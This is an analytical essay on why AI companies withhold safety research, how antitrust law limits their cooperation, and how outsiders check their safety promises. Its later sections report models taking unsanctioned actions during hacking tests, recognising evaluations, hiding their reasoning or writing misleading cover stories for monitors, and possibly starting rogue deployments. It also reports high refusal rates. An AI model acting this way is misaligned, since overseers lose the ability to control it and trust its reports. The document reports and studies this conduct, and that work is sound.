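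Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Patents offer less protection in AI than in some other industries. In 许's report, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasts AI companies with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, cites the design that underlies today's language models, which Google published in 2017. Google patented parts of the technology, but he says nobody paid it for them.

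Companies also have a reason to publish, because it helps their reputation, particularly among researchers, many of whom want to publish. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki on research and engineering hires by ten AI companies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind made 49% of these hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki thinks DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have contributed. Staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed other things, including rivals' pay offers and low morale, so the figures don't show how much of the drop the rules caused.

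### The safety hoarding hypothesis

*On closed-door AI safety research* defines "safety hoarding" as a company's decision, for commercial reasons, not to publish important safety research immediately. Some of the motives it suggests fit the simple model. Business customers may pay more for an AI model that is more reliable than any rival's, and a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable.

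A company that expects governments to tighten the rules might also keep a safety method private until they do, so that it can comply at once while its rivals struggle. It might wait to publish until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. If it finds a safeguard that works but costs too much to use, it might keep that private because publishing it would invite people to ask why the company's own products lack it.

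A company that expects regulation has more reason to keep its safety methods private if they would help it comply. The prospect of a law might therefore make companies more secretive before it passes, even if the law itself makes them more open.

If companies do hoard safety research, according to the essay, some would probably release models that another company's unpublished method would have made safer. Several teams would also spend time solving the same problem. Outside researchers would have to guess what the companies had already done, and might neglect an important question because they assumed a company was working on it.

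The essay's author is confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal but "much less confident" about why, and thinks ordinary explanations probably account for most of it. The author also raises objections to the hoarding hypothesis. Publishing is a good way to build a reputation for safety, and if a company waits, a rival may publish the same result first. Hoarding could also have benefits, since each company would need its own safety team, which might understand its methods better than a team that copied them. Thurnherr similarly argues that some duplication among government institutes is useful in a young field, because if everyone relies on the same method, everyone shares its mistakes.

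The essay's evidence about AI companies is staff accounts, the Financial Times report on DeepMind, and a comparison with self-driving car firms that withheld crash data. This evidence fits hoarding, but it also fits overworked researchers and nervous press offices. Looking at which work stays unpublished could help distinguish these explanations. A company that hoards would hold back its most valuable methods, while a company short of time would mostly leave its minor results unwritten. Checking this requires access to the unpublished work, which the essay suggests giving to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

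### Good reasons for keeping research private

A good paper takes weeks of work, and the people who could write it are often busy preparing the next model. Much safety work is also engineering, such as building a better filter or a cleaner set of training examples. This work may matter a great deal to the product but contain nothing new enough for a paper. In the table's last row, the effort of writing up the minor improvement (3) exceeds the benefit to others (2), so nobody loses much if the company doesn't publish it.

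Publishing some findings would help attackers. If a red team discovers a phrase that makes a widely used model explain how to grow a pathogen, publishing the phrase would let anyone use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that companies should withhold such details and does not count this as hoarding.

Safety research can also speed up AI development in general. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also made language models pleasant enough to use that they became profitable products, and the profits paid for more powerful models. People still argue about whether publishing it made the world safer.

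The essay mentions two further reasons. Early findings may cause a false alarm, which could make people less willing to believe the next warning. Models also learn from text on the internet, so papers that describe AI systems deceiving their developers might make later systems slightly more likely to do so. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", suggests filtering such papers out of the training data so that researchers can continue to publish them.

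*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* takes a much less cautious view. It is about governments that run their own AI projects, but the reasoning applies to companies too. It argues that alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model, so a developer that publishes them keeps its lead while its rivals become less likely to lose control of their systems. It concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability. For these, it recommends removing the details that matter for capability where possible, and otherwise accepting a small disadvantage. It also classes red-teaming results as mostly safe to publish, which is hard to reconcile with the pathogen example unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

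Few of these reasons justify keeping material from everyone. A working attack should not be published, but a rival whose model has the same weakness needs to know about it, and a government may too. Lack of time explains why a company didn't write a polished paper, but a rough note would take far less work. The danger of helping attackers is a much weaker excuse for refusing to show a finding to a trusted body in confidence than for withholding it from the public.

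### Why a company might gain by sharing

Another argument is that companies will share safety research even while they keep everything else secret, because customers can compare capabilities more easily than safety. If Claude can do a task that ChatGPT can't, Anthropic can demonstrate this in minutes and win the customer. If ChatGPT blackmails a customer, it is much harder for Anthropic to prove that Claude never would, because such failures are rare. The customer may avoid AI altogether. One company's accident therefore hurts its rivals too, and a company gains few sales by keeping a safety method secret.

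In the model, this means C is low. If C falls from 30 to 10 and the other figures stay the same, publishing is worth 20 + 5 − 10 = 15 to the company, so it shares the method. But the same reasoning implies that companies will do too little safety research. A company that receives 25 from a published method would not spend 40 to develop it, even though the industry would gain 100.

The argument is weaker for everyday safety work, because customers notice its results. They can tell when a model refuses a harmless request or fakes a passing test in their code, and can compare the model with a rival's. A company that fixes such a fault has good commercial reasons to keep the fix private.

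Companies may therefore be fairly open about rare and catastrophic failures but secretive about ordinary reliability. French-Owen's and Gao's accounts of OpenAI fit this pattern. Together they suggest that the company publishes most of its work on existential risk but little of its practical safety work. Anthropic has also published research on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and DeepMind has published a long paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. Adler's experience fits less well, because the work that met resistance was about existential risk.

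The pattern could also change if better tests let customers compare how likely two models are to cause serious harm. The safer company would then win more business. That would encourage investment in safety, but it would also give the company more reason to keep its safety methods from rivals.

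## How safety knowledge passes between competing companies

Suppose a company has found a way to stop its model from faking passing tests in the code it writes, and is willing to share it. Five things have to happen before a rival's customers benefit:

1. Disclosure. The company tells others that the method exists and works. Commercial motives, lack of time or fear of helping attackers may stop it here, and a rival can't ask for a method it has never heard of.
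2. Detail. The rival needs enough information to reproduce the method. A paper can explain the idea but leave out the training examples, the settings and the attempts that failed.
3. Fit. The method has to work on the rival's model. A filter that reads users' messages is easy to move. The rival would have to rebuild a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, because no two companies' models work alike inside.
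4. Running cost. Some safeguards use a second model to check every answer, which takes computing power and slows the reply.
5. Adoption. The rival's managers have to decide to use the method, even if it delays a release or annoys customers.

If each of the five steps has an independent 70% chance of success, the method reaches the rival's customers only 17% of the time (0.7^5). Guaranteeing disclosure alone raises that to 24%. Even if the first four steps always succeed, the chance is only 70%, because the rival can still say no. These figures are illustrative, but they show why openness alone isn't enough. A law could require disclosure in usable detail, or require a level of safety that companies can't reach without this method or a similar one. Otherwise, any company along the way can stop the process without explaining why.

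### Papers, staff and code

Reinforcement learning from human feedback passed all five steps. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, published an early paper on it together in 2017. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he led alignment work. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), and then joined Anthropic. All three companies came to use the method. But it also made their products much better, so nobody had to persuade them to adopt it. Companies don't have that incentive to adopt a method that only adds cost.

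Staff who change employers can supply much of the detail that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, but trade-secret law still forbids departing staff from taking confidential designs with them. Hiring also spreads safety knowledge haphazardly, because the companies that attract the best researchers may not be the ones with the worst safeguards.

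Researchers at rival companies sometimes write papers together, as OpenAI and DeepMind researchers did in 2017. Each company then has staff who have worked with the method in the paper and can help colleagues understand its details and adapt it to the company's own systems. But a joint paper contains only what both companies are willing to publish, and other developers learn no more from it than from any other paper.

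### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies set up in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted misuse, and capabilities that could endanger the public. These are mostly warnings, so a member might learn that its model has a dangerous flaw without learning how to fix it.

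Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much has passed between members. The forum does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startup or smaller developer, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Nuclear operators also exchange incident reports in confidence, but they are overseen by a regulator that can shut down a plant.

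In 2026 the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had limited members' discussions of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation is partly a safety problem, because the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Companies could catch more of it by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions. Meserole said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

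### The joint evaluation of 2025

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 flattered users to some degree.

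OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflicted. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get them to bypass their restrictions. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes.

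In the exercise, outsiders with different tests and no reason to be lenient tested each company's models. Each company learned of faults in its models but had to work out the fixes itself. Because the exercise covered only released models, any fault it found was already in a product available to the public. Felstead suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. They may also not have wanted a rival to see their next product.

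Some of the sharing since then has made such tests easier to repeat. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that finds faults in AI models but does not fix them. One model puts another through simulated situations, and a third scores the tested model's behavior. Because Petri comes as working code and can test any company's models, it avoids most of the problems of missing detail and poor fit with other companies' models.

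### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a violation requires an agreement. A company that slows down on its own is not breaking section 1, but two companies that agree to slow down may be.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. If two carmakers agree to build fewer cars, customers have less choice and may pay more. An agreement to delay a new AI model looks similar, since customers get a worse product for longer.

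A court might not accept safety as a justification for the delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and said that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies would have a stronger defence if they could show that their agreement improved competition, for instance by making possible a product that customers would otherwise not trust.

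Felstead applied the law to four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and adequate precautions are in place.

| Version of the pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
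| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise each other to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each company separately promises one auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Still risky, though objective tests might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law tells companies to pause | None |

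Antitrust law complicates the case for voluntary commitments. A voluntary pause is lawful only if companies do not agree on it, but without an agreement each has to worry that the others will carry on. Of the four options, only the legal requirement binds rivals without antitrust risk.

The companies also risk being sued, both by the government and by private plaintiffs, who can normally claim three times their losses. If a pause reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million.

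### What the law already protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to joint research, covering theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and exchange of research information. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and the companies can limit their liability to actual losses, or $240 million in the example. The act could therefore protect two companies that jointly develop a safeguard or a test, but it would not protect an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. According to Just Security, companies can rarely use the act's notification procedure for urgent work, because it suits formal contracts better than a quick call between researchers.

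Cybersecurity offers a closer precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The act might cover some AI safety research, but Congress wrote it with ordinary software in mind. Its future is also uncertain. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

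Meanwhile, general guidance has become scarcer. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Two months later the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that companies should not run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports.

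### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but its text is much broader, covering theft or misuse by hostile states, help with weapons or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, AI that improves itself dangerously, and unauthorised access.

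For these risks, the bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance, including staff, software and data. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

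To claim the exemption when sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had any other purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption for exchanging information would not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market or swapping price data. Even if the companies proved their case, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop their cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase the overall risk.

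These conditions fit a warning about a stolen model better than they fit many safety methods. A company that receives a training technique would have to use it only for security, which may be impossible if the technique makes a model both safer and more useful. Methods for ordinary reliability may not concern any of the listed risks. The bill would also keep notices of agreed delays from the public, so companies could lawfully slow the whole industry without outsiders learning why or what they had agreed to.

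The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and PolicyRisk (2026) lists no roll-call votes on it. The House received a companion bill on the same day the Senate received its own (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Earlier in the year, senators had also tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

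### A real barrier or a convenient excuse

Companies that coordinate on safety risk being sued, as events in September 2026 showed. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued those three companies and Anthropic. The subscribers consider the statements evidence of an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to any company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Anyone can file a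 lawsuit, so this one is little evidence of how a court would rule, but it can still make a company's lawyers more cautious.

The companies' response to distillation is better evidence that the fear is real. American companies all lose when a foreign rival copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to work together against it, yet the forum's members had not even discussed countermeasures. This evidence calls for some caution because Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Just Security also argues for the bill, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors. The writers admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

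Sceptics doubt the companies' motives for requesting an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors, while the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

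The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The joint evaluation and the forum's agreement both went ahead without an exemption.

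Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to companies slowing down together, but it is a poor reason for keeping a finished safety method secret. A company that publishes a method for everyone is not making an agreement with a competitor, so section 1 gives it almost no reason to hold back. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers therefore needs another explanation. Private conversations about unreleased models carry more antitrust risk because they could reveal a rival's plans and release dates. An agreement to pause carries the most risk.

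Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulating AI in advance to either an exemption or guidance. Guidance would be quicker and easier to correct than a new law, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as those who sued in September.

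### Why sharing does not oblige anyone to adopt a method

Suppose that Congress removed every antitrust risk and companies shared everything they knew about safety. A company could then get a rival's new safeguard for free, but would still have to pay to run it. If the company spends $2 billion a year on computing to answer users and the safeguard adds 5%, running it costs $100 million a year. Suppose the safeguard would prevent an average of $400 million of harm a year, of which only $60 million would fall on the company itself. The company would then lose a net $40 million a year by using the safeguard, even though society as a whole would gain a net $300 million.

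Sharing a safeguard can still make a competing company somewhat more likely to adopt it. The company saves the cost of developing its own version, and customers or journalists may ask why it has not adopted a publicly known safeguard. Anthropic has come closest to promising adoption, in a clause about matching a competitor's better safeguards, but it decides for itself when that clause applies.

Companies could instead agree that none of them will release a model without the safeguard. The Schiff–Banks bill would probably protect such an agreement, as a limit on release, if the safeguard addressed one of the listed risks. But the bill would not require any company to join the agreement, and one that stayed out would save $100 million a year.

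## Whether outsiders can check the promises

A company that promises a safeguard and then skips it saves as much money as one that never made the promise, and it still gets credit for the promise until somebody notices. The value of a voluntary commitment therefore depends on what outsiders can find out. They can read what the company publishes, but they need its permission to test an unreleased model or read an internal report.

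### What companies can show in public

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023, using only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. The companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

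The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company got a point if the researchers found published evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and a zero if they didn't. A zero can mean that the company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

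Nobody can tell from the average score alone whether companies mostly keep or mostly break their promise to protect model weights. Suppose that 80% of companies protect their weights, but only a fifth of those describe their protections in public. The average score would be 16%, very close to the real one, and about three-quarters of the companies with a zero would have kept their promise. The average would also be 16% if only 16% of companies protected their weights and all of them said so. A few signatories may also score zero because they develop hardly any models and so have few weights to protect.

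A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction when the commitment is to reward outsiders who find flaws, because companies have good reason to publicise a reward that only works if people know about it. Yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34%. Salesforce, for example, has a reward programme but does not specify that it covers the company's AI systems.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and got most of their points automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House text never defined what protecting children would involve, so Wang and colleagues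 gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against that goal.

One proposal is that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions. This makes checking easier, but the company still decides which actions to list and whether they are enough.

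### Promises too vague to break

More disclosure helps only if the promise is clear enough to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses the wording of twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Companies could score much higher by adopting provisions that others already use. A company that combined the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

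The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to develop. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Its score for Anthropic applies to the policy of May 2025, not the 2026 version. The researchers judged only what companies had promised, not what they did. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for such results.

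The researchers gave firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones, and firm commitments are also easier to check. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a certain safety test, an inspector needs only the test result and the release date. But no record could prove that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" a delay, because releasing the model at once is also consistent with that wording. Most of the frameworks used discretionary wording about pausing.

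All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat, so an inspector would have to know what every rival's model could do.

Few companies had assigned anyone to check whether they kept their promises. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk assessment on time without checking whether it was correct.

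Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for holding them to account.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information, but no company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

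The table compares the three assessments for some of the companies they cover.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
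| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI scored 83% because it could show that it had met most of the terms of a loosely worded text, and 33% because its own framework fell far short of what SaferAI would expect in a high-risk industry. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it contained more explicit promises about working out how a disaster might happen. But the institute's experts, who also considered research, governance and other conduct, rated Meta well below Google DeepMind.

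Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because all three assessments depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. A careful company that publishes little will do badly in every column, while a careless one may score better than it deserves if its documents are well written.

### What closer access shows

Outsiders who want to know what a company does, rather than what it writes, need access to its models or its internal evidence.

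| What the outsider gets | What this makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A released model | Testing the product that customers use | Any danger has already reached the public |
| A model before release | Finding faults while the company can still fix them or delay the launch | The company usually chooses the tester and the time available |
| An unredacted internal report | Following the company's whole argument and questioning its evidence | The company chooses what goes into the report |

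Wang and colleagues cite research showing that companies' policies discourage outsiders from investigating even released products, because researchers who probe a model for weaknesses may fear legal action. Early access is rarer. In their study, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, because both had agreed to give the American AI safety institute direct access to their models.

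In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute showed that a well-placed tester can learn a lot about AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing their hacking abilities. Among other things, the models tried to set up false identities online and to slip harmful code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

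An ordinary customer would have struggled to discover this. As Anthropic explains in an account of incidents in its own tests, evaluators normally run such tests without the cyber safeguards that protect the released product. The findings therefore show how a model may behave if its safeguards fail, or inside a company whose staff use a less restricted version, rather than what customers would experience.

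When the institute replayed the scenario, however, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may only be better at recognising a test, and even a tester with complete access to a model still has to work out which.

### Reading the unredacted version

A test can show that a model does something dangerous, but not why the company thought the risk acceptable. Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its policy lets it remove text from the public version for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting trade secrets and training methods, preventing misuse, and preserving people's privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to try to explain it briefly. In one report, it redacted an entire appendix.

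Readers need a reviewer who has seen the redacted text to tell them whether it would change their minds. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR everything it had removed and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR found them justified on balance and accurately marked. METR also tested the argument itself. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions brought out something it had not made clear before, and that the work helped speed up some changes in its practices.

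Two more reviews followed in 2026. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work at Anthropic or elsewhere. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Its reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

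Anthropic has promised much less than it has sometimes done. Its policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, a threshold GovAI calls "a very high bar", and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are that extensive. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, but Anthropic may keep the result private.

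According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. Anthropic did have an AI model, Mythos 5, review the report with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An AI reviewer can search far more material than a person could read in the same time. But Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, which was also among the models whose risks the report was meant to assess.

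In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months in some 133 million chats with contractors. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this from Anthropic's products. The admission is good evidence that the company publishes some bad news about itself, but also that a serious gap in its safeguards can last for most of a year before the public hears of it.

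Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show the complete report to at least 200 of them, who can object if they think the public version hides too much. It also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees know more than any outside reviewer, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

Timing limits what outside reviewers can achieve. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to its board and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report, but it does not promise to wait. A reviewer might therefore find a serious mistake after the company has acted on the report.

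### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model it has not released, is the hardest case to check. Customers can't test the model, and no launch date forces the company to finish a test or publish a report. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

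AI companies don't release every model they use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was making heavy use of Model 2 for coding and generating data, but had no plans to release it. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. Outsiders would have had the same problem even with all those test results.

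The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of making that determination, even if its staff started using the model earlier. If Anthropic underestimates a model's risks, it may not have to report on the model at all.

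In November 2026, sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

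The sources were anonymous, and some of them may have wanted to influence an argument inside their companies. But there were more than two dozen, and neither company's quoted reply disputes their account of the models. The public has also seen some of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without using the model, but they have no comparable way to check whether Anthropic can control the model.

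Reserving the strongest models for internal use would make the promises even harder for outsiders to check. It would keep the models away from criminals, but also from the customers, academics and journalists who find many of the faults in released products.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of internal deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

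Such a finding goes out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and its review covered only models the companies had by mid-March. Future reviewers may also learn less from the same access. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anthropic warns that AI systems inside a company might manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. The company could then be as mistaken as the reviewer, and sharing everything it knew would not help.

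### Whether confidential review can protect secrets

Publishing every detail of a safeguard can help attackers, and Wang and colleagues accept that this applies to the security of model weights. But for each of their three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and knowing that would help a thief very little.

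When even a short public description of its safeguards would be dangerous, a company can show the evidence to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer then tells the public only whether the safeguards are good enough. However, each additional reader could leak the evidence, and the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment. A nonprofit under contract may be suitable for most trade secrets, but details that could help someone build a weapon may call for a government body with security-cleared staff. METR's reviews show that companies can share sensitive material with outsiders when they want to.

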